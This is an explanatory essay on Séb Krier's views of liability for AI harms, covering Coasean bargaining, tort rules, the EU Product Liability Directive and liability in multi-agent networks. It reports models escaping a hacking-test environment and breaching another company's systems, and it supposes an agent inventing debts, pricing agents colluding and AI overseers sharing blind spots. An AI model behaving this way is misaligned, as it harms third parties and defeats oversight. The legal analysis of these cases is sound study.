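# Séb Krier on Liability and Legal Frameworks for AI Harms

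## Krier's legal background and his case for bargaining under general law

Séb Krier is a former disputes lawyer who leads frontier policy development at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Broadly, he thinks people should settle most of the harms they do one another through deals negotiated by AI systems, while the state supplies the general law and courts that enforce those deals. He distrusts detailed rules from a central regulator, but makes an exception for catastrophic dangers such as engineered pathogens.

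Krier studied law at King's College London. The Foresight Institute's profile, *Séb Krier*, lists Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner among the firms where he practised, and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust gives his specialism as international disputes and human rights. He joined the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence in 2018 as a policy adviser and became its head of regulation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's profile, *Séb Krier*, credits him with leading the world's first comprehensive review of AI in the public sector and designing policy on the oversight of automated decisions. He then moved to Stanford's Cyber Policy Centre and later to DeepMind. He has therefore worked both on legal disputes over past harm and on rules meant to govern future conduct, though this career history says little about his views.

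Krier's views are scattered across several sources. The main one is *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), a long guest essay he wrote for the Cosmos Institute in a personal capacity. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) lists legal liability among the safeguards it proposes for networks of AI agents (systems that take actions, such as buying or sending things, on someone's behalf). Krier is the fourth of its five authors, all at Google DeepMind, and outsiders can't tell which sentences are his. The other sources are interviews and posts that mention law only in passing. In Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, for instance, he counts court cases and legal compliance among the things that slow the spread of AI, and says that courts and regulators should be using the technology too.

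### The legal terms

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. If a roofer working next door drops a slate through your windscreen, you can sue the roofer even though you had no contract with each other.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. For example, a shopkeeper mops the floor without putting out a warning sign, and a customer slips and breaks a wrist. In deciding what counts as reasonable, courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence and give a good deal of weight to industry standards, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare.

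Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a neighbour who has to pay if their pet tiger bites off your hand, no matter how good the cage was.

Product liability falls on the makers and sellers of a defective product, such as a kettle whose bad wiring starts a kitchen fire. Some legal scholars would extend it to companies whose AI applications have defective designs, as *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes in a review of legal approaches to AI agents. Software companies have been hard to sue because most tort liability concerns harm in the physical world, though the newsletter Hyperdimensional argues that this protection was already weakening before powerful AI arrived.

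Ex post accountability means legal consequences imposed after harm, mainly through courts, as when a driver knocks down a cyclist and has to pay damages. An ex ante rule applies before any harm, like the requirement to pass a driving test.

### The argument of the essay

Krier begins with externalities, the effects of one person's actions on other people. He draws on a 1986 paper by Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showing that externalities are the norm when information is imperfect and markets are incomplete. Krier accepts this result but disputes the conclusion economists and officials have usually drawn from it, that the state must step in nearly everywhere.

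His objection, which comes from Friedrich Hayek, is that the official who writes the rule doesn't know what the people directly involved know. Much of that knowledge is tacit. A household may have a dozen reasons for preferring one street to the next, and it reveals them only through what it chooses and what it will pay. A planner who can't see any of this falls back on a blunt rule, which interest groups then learn to exploit.

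The alternative comes from Ronald Coase, whose 1960 article "The Problem of Social Cost" considers how a polluter and a neighbour might bargain. If bargaining is easy, the two can find a deal that leaves both better off than either a ban or no restrictions. Krier pairs Coase with Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities that run fisheries and forests by their own local rules. Such arrangements are usually prevented by transaction costs, which are the time, money and effort needed to find the other parties, agree terms and enforce the deal. You can't easily find everyone your leaf blower annoys and sign a contract with each of them, which is why blanket bans exist.

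Krier imagines that each person has an AI agent that represents them and takes account of detailed preferences, such as being willing to put up with loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday. Millions of these agents could trade with one another in fractions of a second, and legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies. Automated escrow (money held until both sides have done what they agreed) and reputation scores would handle most enforcement. Questions that shouldn't be decided by money, such as the character of a neighbourhood, could go to a vote in which everyone counts equally.

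Courts stay. If a haulier's agent agrees to a fee and the haulier then refuses to pay, Krier wants a neutral judge with the power to make it pay, and he calls this a "non-negotiable role for the state". In his phrase the state becomes a "framework guarantor" where it used to be a central planner. (He also places agents inside nested layers of rules, with the law outermost.)

The harms in Krier's essay are mostly old ones, like fumes, noise, sugar and ugly buildings, and AI serves as the negotiator. Krier doesn't address who should pay when the AI itself does the damage. Any answer drawn from the essay is an inference, probably a fair one, about how he would extend his argument.

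### The delivery truck, with numbers

Krier's best example is a delivery truck planning its route. You have a child with asthma, so your agent broadcasts a price for bringing diesel fumes down your street. The truck's agent works out whether paying this "clean air fee" to you and your neighbours is cheaper than taking another route. If a neighbour is in labour and needs the fastest way to hospital, everyone's agents drop the price to clear her path.

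Krier gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Using the street saves the truck's owner £6 compared with the detour. The fumes cost residents a total of £4 on one street and £10 on another, where more people have asthma. Either the truck's owner or the residents can hold the starting entitlement, meaning the legal right a party has before any bargaining.

| | Residents start with a right to clean air | Owner starts with a right to use the street |
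|---|---|---|
| **Fumes cost £4** | Truck drives through; owner pays residents between £4 and £6 | Truck drives through; nobody pays |
| **Fumes cost £10** | Truck takes the detour; nobody pays | Truck takes the detour; residents pay owner between £6 and £10 |

On the £4 street, if the residents hold the right, the owner can offer them £5 to let the truck through. This leaves them £1 better off after putting up with the fumes, and the owner keeps £1 of the £6 saving. If the owner holds the right, the residents would pay up to £4 to keep the truck away, but the owner wants at least £6, so the truck drives through for free. The residents are then £4 worse off and the owner £6 better off.

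On the £10 street, the truck takes the detour whoever holds the right. If the residents hold it, the owner won't pay £10 to save £6. If the owner holds it, the residents have to pay the owner, say, £8 to take the detour.

So the larger of the two sums determines the route, and the law determines who bears the cost. Economists call the general claim the Coase theorem. Medema (2020), who traces its history, states it in two parts. If the parties are rational and transaction costs are zero, resources go to an efficient use whoever starts with the rights. For that use to be the same whoever starts with them, it must also be true, roughly, that an extra pound is worth as much to each person however rich they are, and that nobody's valuation depends on what they can afford.

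Krier's account implicitly gives the right to the residents, so the truck pays them. Likewise, a developer must find the price at which every homeowner would agree, and a factory must buy the consent of 10,000 neighbours. The theorem applies equally well if the entitlement is reversed, but then the family with the asthmatic child has to pay for clean air, which is a much less attractive picture of the future.

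### Who starts with the right

Krier acknowledges that although bargaining can work whichever rights are the default, the choice of default determines who ends up richer. He also gives two reasons why the choice can change the outcome itself.

One is wealth. A poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash now, whatever the pollution does to him. Wealth can also limit a buyer, as in the truck example. Suppose the residents of the £10 street have only £5 to spare. If they hold the right, they ask £10 and the truck goes round. If the truck's owner holds it, they can't raise the £6 needed to divert the truck, so it comes through. The route now depends on who holds the right, because Medema's further condition isn't met.

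The other is the endowment effect, where people demand more to give up something they own than they would have paid to get it. Suppose the residents of the £4 street would demand £7 to give up their right to clean air. The owner won't pay £7 to save £6, so the truck now takes the detour if the residents hold the right and drives through if they don't. Krier asks whether agents should correct for this effect or represent it faithfully, but doesn't answer.

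Wealth will seldom change the outcome of a bargain over a fee of a few pounds, but it easily could when someone's health or home is at stake, and those are the harms people usually take legal action over.

As a lawyer might, Krier looks first to existing law for the starting rights, many of which centuries of jurisprudence have already settled. He thinks democratic politics should change them where needed. He calls the existing political systems ossified, slow and captured, and expects AI agents to improve them by helping citizens to deliberate and governments to listen. He also wants some rules to remain stable, because constant renegotiation of property rights would destroy the incentive to invest.

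This is a sensible answer for fumes and noise, since courts have long heard such disputes, largely under nuisance law, a branch of tort. There is little precedent for harm done by AI agents, and *Agents of Chaos* describes the lack of established doctrine on failures of autonomous agents as an open problem. People bargaining over these harms therefore have much less existing law to start from, and the burden shifts to the political systems, which Krier thinks work poorly.

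### Whether cheap bargaining produces deals

The table is based on the assumption that two sides who could both gain from a deal will reach one. Hovenkamp says in *The Coase Theorem and Arthur Cecil Pigou* that Coase was too confident of this, even where only two parties are involved. On the £4 street, a deal would produce £2 of gain, but the theorem doesn't specify how to divide it. If each side holds out for the full £2, there is no deal and neither side gets any of it.

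Agents don't obviously fix this. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives an example in which one agent is instructed to offer a discount only after three refusals, and the other to walk away after two. A deal is possible, but they will never reach it, however fast they negotiate. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to lower the costs of searching and contracting but also to cause congestion and obscure prices, and they treat the net effect as an empirical question. The evidence is still at an early stage. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a benchmark for whether self-interested agents cooperate in a bargaining task, and describes contracts that such agents negotiate and carry out themselves as largely unexplored.

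In larger groups, one resident may hold out for an absurd price because the deal needs everyone's agreement. Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club to address this. Each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept, software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same clearing price. He argues that homeowners then gain nothing by inflating their figures and may prevent the deal. But that depends on how the club sets the price. If it uses the highest minimum, the homeowner who entered that figure has a strong incentive to inflate it. Krier's second device is a stronger deterrent. People who habitually overbid pay a periodic fee in proportion to the price they claim, so keeping up an inflated claim costs them money.

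Bargaining can also fail for reasons other than transaction costs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms whose automation hurts other firms. Each firm does better by automating, regardless of what the others do, so an agreement to hold back collapses even if negotiating it is free. According to the paper, Coase himself acknowledged that private bargaining breaks down when many parties are involved.

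A reader commenting on the essay at the Cosmos Institute worried that someone with a stronger agent could cheat the payment system, and that a world with contracts for everything would favour the rich. Krier would give poorer citizens vouchers for a basic agent, on the model of public defenders. This would give everyone a representative but wouldn't close the gap between basic agents and very good ones.

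### Strangers

Everything so far concerns people who can find each other beforehand. The truck's fumes are predictable and recurring, and they fall on a known street. But suppose the same truck's brakes fail and it hits a cyclist from another town. That morning, the owner didn't know the brakes would fail, and neither the owner nor the cyclist knew the other existed. They couldn't have made a deal even if negotiation were free, because they didn't know there was anything to negotiate about.

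Accident victims are usually in the cyclist's position, as is the passer-by in Weil's other example of strict liability, who is hit by rubble from a nearby dynamite blast. Tort exists for these people because it lets a court value the injury afterwards and make the injurer pay, without any prior agreement between them. An owner who expects to pay also has a reason to service the brakes.

A defender of Krier could say that agents might trade in risk instead of harm. The cyclist's agent would quote a standing fee for sharing the road with trucks, and owners with well-kept brakes would pay less. This might work, much like insurance, for risks that both sides can measure. But the truck's owner knows the most about its brakes and gains by saying they are sound. With a new AI system, even the developer may have no good estimate of the risk on which to base a price. And after a crash, a court would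 still have to determine whether the brakes were as described, asking much the same questions as in a negligence case.

Krier doesn't discuss accidents of this kind. His list of what the state must keep defining and enforcing includes basic property rights, contract law, criminal justice and constitutional rights, but not tort. His appeal to centuries of jurisprudence presumably covers tort, since an entitlement not to be hit by a truck is worth little unless someone pays when it happens, but this is an interpretation. His essay is about neighbours, who can bargain, and the cyclist's claim has to come from law that he assumes but doesn't describe.

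## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users

Krier comes closest to describing that law when he asks whom an AI agent should obey. He thinks it should answer to layers of governance nested like Russian dolls, rather than to a single master. He describes three layers: the law on the outside, then the company providing the agent, then the person using it. He is mainly concerned here with what agents may do, and doesn't specify who would pay for the damage.

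### The three layers

The state enforces the outermost layer, and nobody can opt out of it. Krier writes that an agent can't help you hire a hitman or knock a hospital's computers offline, any more than a word processor gives you immunity for a fraudulent cheque. The comparison places the blame on the user, since nobody would sue the maker of the word processor. But an agent, unlike a word processor, might pick the victims and write the lies. The comparison becomes less useful as the agent does more of the work.

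The companies that offer agents form the next layer, inside the law. Each can set its own rules, including topics its agent won't discuss, and users who dislike the rules can go elsewhere. Krier expects this competition to be the main force that makes agents loyal to their users, because switching will be very easy. Contracts govern this layer, so a provider's terms of service could settle who bears the loss if, for example, an agent books the wrong flight. But competition only discourages harms that a provider's customers mind. If your agent ruthlessly squeezes refunds out of small shops, you have no reason to switch, and the shopkeepers can't take their business elsewhere because they aren't the provider's customers.

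This layer may also include several companies. The developer builds the model and the deployer offers a service based on it, and Krier points out that many more firms can now modify models. A travel app's agent might run on a model that one company trained, a second adjusted and a third put in the app.

Krier wants users to have "immense freedom" to tune their agents, within the law and the terms of service. Presumably whoever sets an agent's goals is then responsible for them, though he doesn't say so. He also wants users to have complete privacy over the profile that the agent builds of them. That could make court cases harder to resolve, because the profile may be some of the best evidence of what the user wanted the agent to do.

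### The gaps Krier admits

Krier thinks existing laws "basically criminalize" the serious misuse he lists, which includes fraud and obtaining materials for a bioweapon. He concedes that they need some updating because agents can do new things, mens rea (the guilty mind that most serious crimes require) may be hard to establish, and someone has to divide responsibility along the "value chain" of companies between the original model and the user. He says there are legitimate arguments for filling certain gaps and that lawyers are doing interesting work on them, but he doesn't propose a rule to fill any of them.

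Krier also does not propose a division of responsibility in *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, a Justified Posteriors podcast interview in which he speaks in a personal capacity. He says his job includes liability for agents, which involves asking what existing law prescribes, what happens if something goes wrong and which factors matter. He expects some people to train or instruct agents to do harm, and would respond much as we do with humans, through laws, norms and technical protocols that deter or punish it. He seems inclined to apply existing law and fix it where it fails.

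Herbosch (2025) writes in *Liability for AI Agents* that many scholars doubt tort law can hold developers and deployers liable, because they consider AI models too opaque and unpredictable for ordinary ideas of causation. Herbosch calls this technological exceptionalism. Krier is much closer to the opposite view, that existing tort law can hold developers and deployers liable.

Laws that require mens rea, or a guilty state of mind, are still hard to apply to harm caused by AI agents. Suppose you tell an agent to collect as many of your overdue invoices as it can, and it starts inventing debts because that brings in more money. Fraud generally requires someone to know that a statement is false, or not to care whether it is true. You didn't know, and today's agents don't have intentions in the way people do. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) warns that rules based on intention might therefore shield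 the use of AI from liability, and recommends standards that hold to account the people and companies that design, deploy and use it.

Courts could instead ask whether the agent's conduct would have been unlawful if a human had done it. Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the fictive approach and predicts that it will work less and less well, since judges would have to imagine a human doing things no human could do. The article argues for giving agents legal duties of their own. One reason is that an employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee committed a tort, so treating an agent's user like an employer requires an agent that can commit a tort.

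*Acting with AI* (2026) identifies five factors familiar from tort law for dividing responsibility along the value chain: control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability and deviation from the assigned task. In the invoice example, you authorised the agent to collect real debts, and it deviated from that task. If the deployer advertised it as safe to leave unattended, you also relied on that claim. Both facts shift responsibility from you to the companies. If you noticed the fake debts and let the agent continue, some responsibility shifts back to you. This approach is sensible, but two judges could agree on every factor and still disagree about whether you should pay a tenth of the damages or half.

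### Negligence or strict liability

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, favours negligence. His article on the subject thanks Krier and dozens of other people, including Dean Ball, who disagrees with Ramakrishnan about tort. The acknowledgement therefore suggests that Krier and Ramakrishnan were in contact, but we can't infer from it whether Krier agrees with him.

Negligence is attractive partly because it makes courts examine what people at the company knew, what they tested, and who decided to release the model anyway. A separate article in Lawfare argues that product liability and strict liability focus on the technology, which lets engineers dissociate themselves from the harm. Negligence also protects developers from liability for harm that occurs despite reasonable care.

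Gabriel Weil, who gave the tiger and dynamite examples of strict liability discussed earlier, would extend liability beyond negligence. The host of The Cognitive Revolution introduces him in the interview *Liability for AI Harms* as believing that liability law may be the best tool for shaping developers' decisions. That depends on what developers expect to pay. A Lawfare article on AI agents explains that a company may skip a precaution if it costs more than the claims the company expects to pay.

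To compare the rules, suppose a developer expects to earn £300,000 from a new agent. There's a 1% chance that the agent will do £50 million of damage to strangers, an expected loss of £500,000. A safety test costing £200,000 would cut the chance to 0.4% and the expected loss to £200,000. The test would prevent £300,000 of expected damage for £200,000, so a court would probably consider the developer careless for skipping it.

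| Rule | What the developer does | Developer's expected profit | Expected loss left with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No liability** | Launches without the test | £300,000 | £500,000 |
| **Negligence** | Runs the test and launches | £100,000 | £200,000 |
| **Strict liability** | Doesn't launch | £0 | £0 |

Under negligence, the developer runs the test and owes nothing more, so strangers bear the remaining risk. Under strict liability, launching would cost £400,000, half for the test and half in expected damages, and the agent earns less than that. Strict liability makes the developer consider whether to launch at all, which courts seldom consider in a negligence case.

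However, this answer can be wrong, because the £300,000 covers only the developer's earnings, and users may gain much more than they pay. If that extra gain is £250,000, the agent does more good than harm, but strict liability keeps it off the market unless the developer can raise the price.

The table also assumes the court knows about the test. With a new kind of AI system, the most useful precaution may be a technique that nobody has invented yet, and a court can't call a developer careless for failing to use it. A developer who pays for every accident has a reason to look for it. This argument for strict liability is strong where the science is immature, but weak for, say, a customer-service bot whose failures are well understood. Keep the Future Human makes a similar distinction, proposing to treat as "abnormally dangerous" only AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous.

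### Contract, and people who have none

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, would rely more on contract and less on tort. He thinks Americans already overuse tort and that it burdens businesses everywhere. A hospital buying a diagnostic agent can negotiate over who pays for mistakes, and it knows far more about how it will use the agent than a judge will years later.

In Hyperdimensional, Ball says that contracts can help with some harms to third parties and that a thousand years of history bear this out. He is frustrated by the obvious objection that an injured stranger has no contract with anyone. A shopping centre, for instance, could admit delivery robots only if their operator promises to compensate any shopper they hit. But this works because the shopping centre controls who enters, and often nobody has that control. Ball accepts that contract doesn't deal with catastrophic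 harms, or with some third-party injuries that he suspects are relatively rare. He outlines a proposal for these cases and compares it to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophe. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

Ball also points out that tort law applies by default unless a statute overrides it, and that no American statute exempts software in general. Section 230, the best-known liability protection for internet companies, protects websites from liability for what their users post. A legislature would therefore have to pass a law to give developers the limited liability Ball wants. Krier's preference for contracts and bargaining resembles Ball's, but Krier also prefers to start from existing law, which would leave tort in place.

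### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has chosen a form of strict liability for defective products, and its revised directive expressly covers software. Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* notes that member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive applies to products that reach the market after that date.

Software counts as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume either point once the injured person has shown that it is likely. Manufacturers are also liable for defects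 that arise after the sale if they still control the product, for example by sending updates.

Under the directive, if a defective model makes an app defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either the app's maker or the model's developer. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control also becomes a manufacturer. Liable companies can then dispute among themselves who ultimately pays. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* reports that AI developers may ask the firms that license their models to waive the right to recover money from the developers. The EU intended the provision on such waivers to protect very small software companies, and it's unclear whether the waivers will become standard.

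This arrangement would fit Krier's scheme well, although he doesn't discuss it. The companies know one another and can bargain over who ultimately pays, and the injured person gets paid without having to take part in the bargaining.

But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property and data used purely for work. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for other harms, but has since withdrawn it. Mozilla (2025) says the withdrawal leaves businesses and consumers with fragmented rules across 27 countries.

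### A user who directs a fraud

Suppose a man tells his AI agent to phone pensioners, pretend to be their bank and talk them out of their savings. Unlike in the invoice example, he intends the fraud, so mens rea is no obstacle. He is guilty of a crime and the pensioners can sue him. Krier, Ramakrishnan, Weil and Ball could all agree on this. But he may have spent the money or vanished, so the pensioners will look for a company to sue.

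The EU directive won't help the pensioners because they lost only money. The deployer's terms of service probably forbid fraud, so it can close the man's account, but this won't compensate them. Other contracts might do more. For example, a payment network could require every company whose agents use it to contribute to refunds for fraud victims. This kind of arrangement supports Ball's case.

The pensioners would argue that the deployer was negligent because a careful one would have noticed an agent making hundreds of calls in a bank's name. But courts are often reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's deliberate crime, or to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. An American rule on joint wrongdoing, which *Acting with AI* cites, also covers anyone who gives substantial assistance to another person's breach of duty, though the helper generally has to know about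 the breach. A deployer doesn't know when it has just signed up a new customer, but it probably does once it has ignored fifty complaints about him.

Strict liability would compensate the pensioners, but it would also make AI companies insure the public against their customers' crimes. That's hard to justify when we don't ask it of phone companies. Holding the deployer liable for negligence seems the better second line of defence here, because the deployer can see the calls and stop them cheaply, while the developer often can't see them at all.

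### A test that reached another company

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in-house in July 2026 when the models got out of the test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had built the models and was running them for its own purposes, with no customer or sale involved, so it was developer, deployer and user at once.

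That removes the problem of dividing responsibility, along with most of what Krier's inner layers could contribute. No outside user's instructions mattered. Customers could in theory have left OpenAI in protest, but Hugging Face wasn't harmed as a customer and couldn't have protected itself by switching providers. Only the law remains, and criminal law may not apply, because hacking offences usually require a person who meant to gain access without permission.

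The EU directive doesn't apply either, since the claimant would be a company and the harm came from a test. Even if the two companies already had a contract about something else, they are unlikely to have set a price for this harm in it.

Negligence fits the incident better than it fits the fraud, because no outside criminal intervened and a developer testing how well a model can hack should foresee that it might hack its way out of the test environment. A court would ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care to contain the test. But there is little settled practice on how secure a test environment should be, and OpenAI would hold most of the evidence.

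Strict liability would avoid that argument. The incident resembles Weil's dynamite blast, since OpenAI was doing something risky for its own purposes and a stranger suffered the damage. We want developers to do more safety testing, but the added expense isn't a very persuasive objection to strict liability. A developer can reduce what it owes by containing its tests better, and under the same rule it would also pay for any damage an untested model caused after release.

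Whichever rule applies, the victim has to find out who caused the harm. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the public and to the European AI Office. It didn't report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language, and it hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal that June. The Institute for Law & AI thinks uncertainty about the legal duty to report may be partly to blame. Strict liability could discourage reporting further, because a company that must pay for every accident has more reason to keep quiet about the ones nobody has traced to it.

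## Liability when many AI agents cause harm together

In the Hugging Face incident, there was little doubt whom to blame once the facts came out. *Distributional AGI Safety* raises a harder case. Tomašev and colleagues, including Krier, argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task people routinely do) might emerge from a network of narrower agents that pass work to one another, rather than arrive as a single system. Such a network, which they call a patchwork AGI, could do things that none of its agents could do alone, much as a company can do things that none of its staff could.

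If such a network does damage, there may be no obvious culprit. The authors describe a "problem of many hands", in which agents share the work and the decisions, so there may be no single agent that is fully responsible for the result. The problem arises in any group of cooperating agents, even one far short of general intelligence. The authors propose that agents deal with one another inside a controlled market whose rules make harmful conduct traceable and expensive.

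### From identity to insurance

Under the proposal, an agent would need a verified identity to enter the market. It would have a cryptographic identifier, which works like a signature nobody can forge, and a central directory would link that identifier to the person or company that legally owns the agent. If the agent created other agents, they would be linked to the same owner.

The market would also record what each agent did and the main factors behind its decisions. Each entry in this ledger would include a mathematical fingerprint of the one before it, so changes to old records would be detectable. Companies would find it harder to keep quiet about accidents because somebody else would hold the record. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that firms sometimes suppress their investigators' findings for fear of creating evidence of negligence.

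Raw logs from thousands of agents would be unreadable, so investigators would need software that reconstructs the chain of events from each agent's instructions, its actions and the state of the systems around it.

Before taking on high-stakes work, an agent would have to put down a deposit. If an independent AI overseer found that it had behaved maliciously or negligently, the deposit would automatically go to the injured party or into an insurance pool. (Krier's own essay also uses escrow, but there it enforces deals between willing parties.)

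Finally, agents would carry insurance, with higher premiums for riskier work. Insurers could refuse to cover agents without proper safeguards. This would keep those agents out of the market, so insurance would work somewhat like a licence.

### The comparison with a company

The authors' main legal argument is an analogy with corporate law. They admit that working out which actions led to an outcome is hard even with one agent, and would probably be "highly non-trivial" with several. But they point out that corporate law already deals with groups by holding the firm liable as a single entity, rather than its individual employees. They take this as a sign that the problem is tractable, as long as someone creates similar legal and technical structures for groups of agents.

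The appeal is clear from how liability works for a bank. You can sue it for ruinous advice without finding out which analyst miscalculated.

However, the analyst is still liable. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, explain that employees remain liable for their own torts, even those they commit on the job. They imagine a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. If Wal-Mart alone were liable, the employee, who is best placed to prevent the killings, would have no legal reason to hold back. Victims usually sue the firm because it has more money, and a group of AI agents may have no money.

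### A £1 million mistake

Tomašev and colleagues describe four agents producing a financial report. Agent A divides up the work. B searches for market news and company filings, C extracts figures such as net income from the filings, and D writes and runs code to analyse trends. A then combines the results into a summary. Nothing goes wrong in their example, so the accident and all the figures that follow are invented.

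Suppose a filing gives a company's net income as (£40m), where the brackets mark a loss. Agent C drops the brackets and reports a £40 million profit. Agent D finds a strong upward trend, agent A writes a glowing summary, and a client who buys the shares loses £1 million. Four different companies own the agents. A belongs to the investment adviser that sold the client the report, and C belongs to a start-up with almost no money.

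The records show C's figure and the original filing, so investigators find the error quickly. They also show that A left out a news story B had sent it about the company's losses. The directory identifies the owners. The overseer finds C negligent, and the client receives C's £50,000 deposit. The start-up's liability insurance covers up to £300,000, but the overseer's finding doesn't bind the insurer, which waits for a court to decide.

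The court puts 40% of the blame on the adviser and 60% on the start-up, so the start-up owes £600,000. (The court might not let the client sue the start-up, since they have no contract with each other and the loss is purely financial.) The start-up's deposit and insurance cover £350,000, and it can't pay the other £250,000.

The insurer may not pay either. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by the foundation model, the general-purpose model an agent runs on, because one fault in it could produce thousands of claims. To check whether the exclusion applies, the insurer could give the model the same filing without any of the start-up's software. If the model still drops the brackets, the insurer has grounds to refuse the claim.

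| | Each owner is liable only for its own share | Each owner is liable for the whole loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurer pays £300,000** | Client recovers £750,000; adviser pays £400,000 | Client recovers £1 million; adviser pays £650,000 |
| **Insurer pays nothing** | Client recovers £450,000; adviser pays £400,000 | Client recovers £1 million; adviser pays £950,000 |

Lawyers call the right-hand column joint and several liability. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, say that American courts dislike dividing damages by contribution because the shares are hard to estimate, and that they make each party liable for the full harm when they can't separate the causes. This helps the client but is harsh on the adviser, which has to cover the share the start-up can't afford. But the adviser chose to use C, and it will probably ask for proof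 of insurance next time.

More simply, the client might be able to sue the adviser for breach of contract, just as you could sue a builder whose electrician left a wire exposed. That depends on the contract's terms, because AI providers often disclaim responsibility for this kind of loss, as *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Gabison and Xian object to placing liability only on the agent that coordinates the others, because nobody would then have a reason to improve the other agents. This would be a smaller problem if the adviser's contract allowed the adviser to recover the money from the start-up and the start-up had enough to pay.

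### Agents with different owners

In the example, most of the client's compensation comes from the adviser, an ordinary company. The group of four agents pays nothing because it doesn't legally exist. It has no bank account, and it broke up when the report was finished. A firm can pay damages because it owns assets and the law treats it as a person. The analogy to a firm assumes shared assets and a legal personality, which agents with four different owners may not have.

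Arbel and colleagues propose to create it. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would have human owners but AI managers, and it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The managing AI would use a secret digital key to give other AIs limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. Anything an AI did with such a permission would count as the A-corp's own act, and the A-corp couldn't argue that the AI had exceeded its authority. If C had read the filing under a permission from the adviser's A-corp, that A-corp would presumably be liable for the missing brackets, and the client wouldn't have to argue about percentages.

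This gives the client someone to sue, but the A-corp may not have enough money to pay. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability as the default, so the owners would normally lose only what they had put in. If the A-corp held £20,000, the client might get only that. Courts can make owners pay personally when they have given a company too little money to meet its likely debts, and Arbel and colleagues want courts to be quick to do so with A-corps. But the client would have to win that argument as well as the original claim. Requiring every A-corp to hold a minimum amount of money or insurance would be more dependable.

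Owners also have good reasons to avoid the directory. Arbel and colleagues note that anyone who risks liability for an agent would prefer it to be hard to trace, and that starting a new copy of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity. A market can turn away unregistered agents, but it can't force a fraudster to register before planting a forged filing on a website for C to find. The trail would then lead to a web page, which Trout and colleagues warn may have changed or disappeared since.

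### An AI overseer is not a court

The deposit is the quickest remedy in the scheme, and the client gets its £50,000 without hiring a lawyer. But negligence is a legal conclusion that a court reaches after hearing both sides, and the loser can usually appeal. The overseer's finding is more like a decision made under a contract, because owners who join the market accept that they may lose their deposits if the overseer rules against them, much as a tenant might let an adjudicator decide who pays for a stained carpet. A court could still disagree with the overseer, and the start-up might sue to get its £50,000 back.

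The overseer could also be wrong. Tomašev and colleagues propose AI judges to check whether an agent has fulfilled a contract, and recognise that these judges could make mistakes. They say the judges need protection against manipulation, and should come from independent bodies and undergo strict performance assessments.

But independence may not be enough. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the foundation models for more than 80% of deployments, so the overseer could easily run on the same model as C, drop the same brackets and clear C of fault. Using a different model would help, as would letting owners and victims appeal to a human, though appeals would slow the process.

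Deposits are also a poor way to cover large losses. To protect this client fully, the start-up would have had to deposit £1 million before C read any filings, and few start-ups could do that.

### Harm without a mistake

The financial report is a fairly easy case, because one agent got a number wrong. Tomašev and colleagues also mention economic research showing that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high by watching the market, without communicating. Suppose the agents of fifty shops do this and customers overpay by £1 million. Investigators with a complete and accurate ledger still wouldn't find an error in it, because each agent charged the price that earned its shop the most.

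In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well on AI agents that make decisions people can't interpret and act at great speed and scale. The five DeepMind authors say that central oversight of large groups of agents may not be possible, and that many of their proposed measures "are yet to be fully developed in practice".

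For harms like this, the comparison with a firm might work better if applied to the company running the market. That company would keep the directory and the ledger, and it could halt trading. It would also be a single legal entity that can hold assets and outlasts any group of agents. Gabison and Xian think a platform's liability may depend on how much control it has, and this company would have a great deal. They add that courts might apply strict liability to the use of multi-agent systems if collusion and cascading failures hurt outsiders too often.

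Tomašev and colleagues don't propose making the market's operator liable. If the operator were liable, it would presumably pass the cost on in fees, so all the owners would share losses that none of them had caused alone. That seems fairer than leaving the customers to bear them.

### What insurers can price

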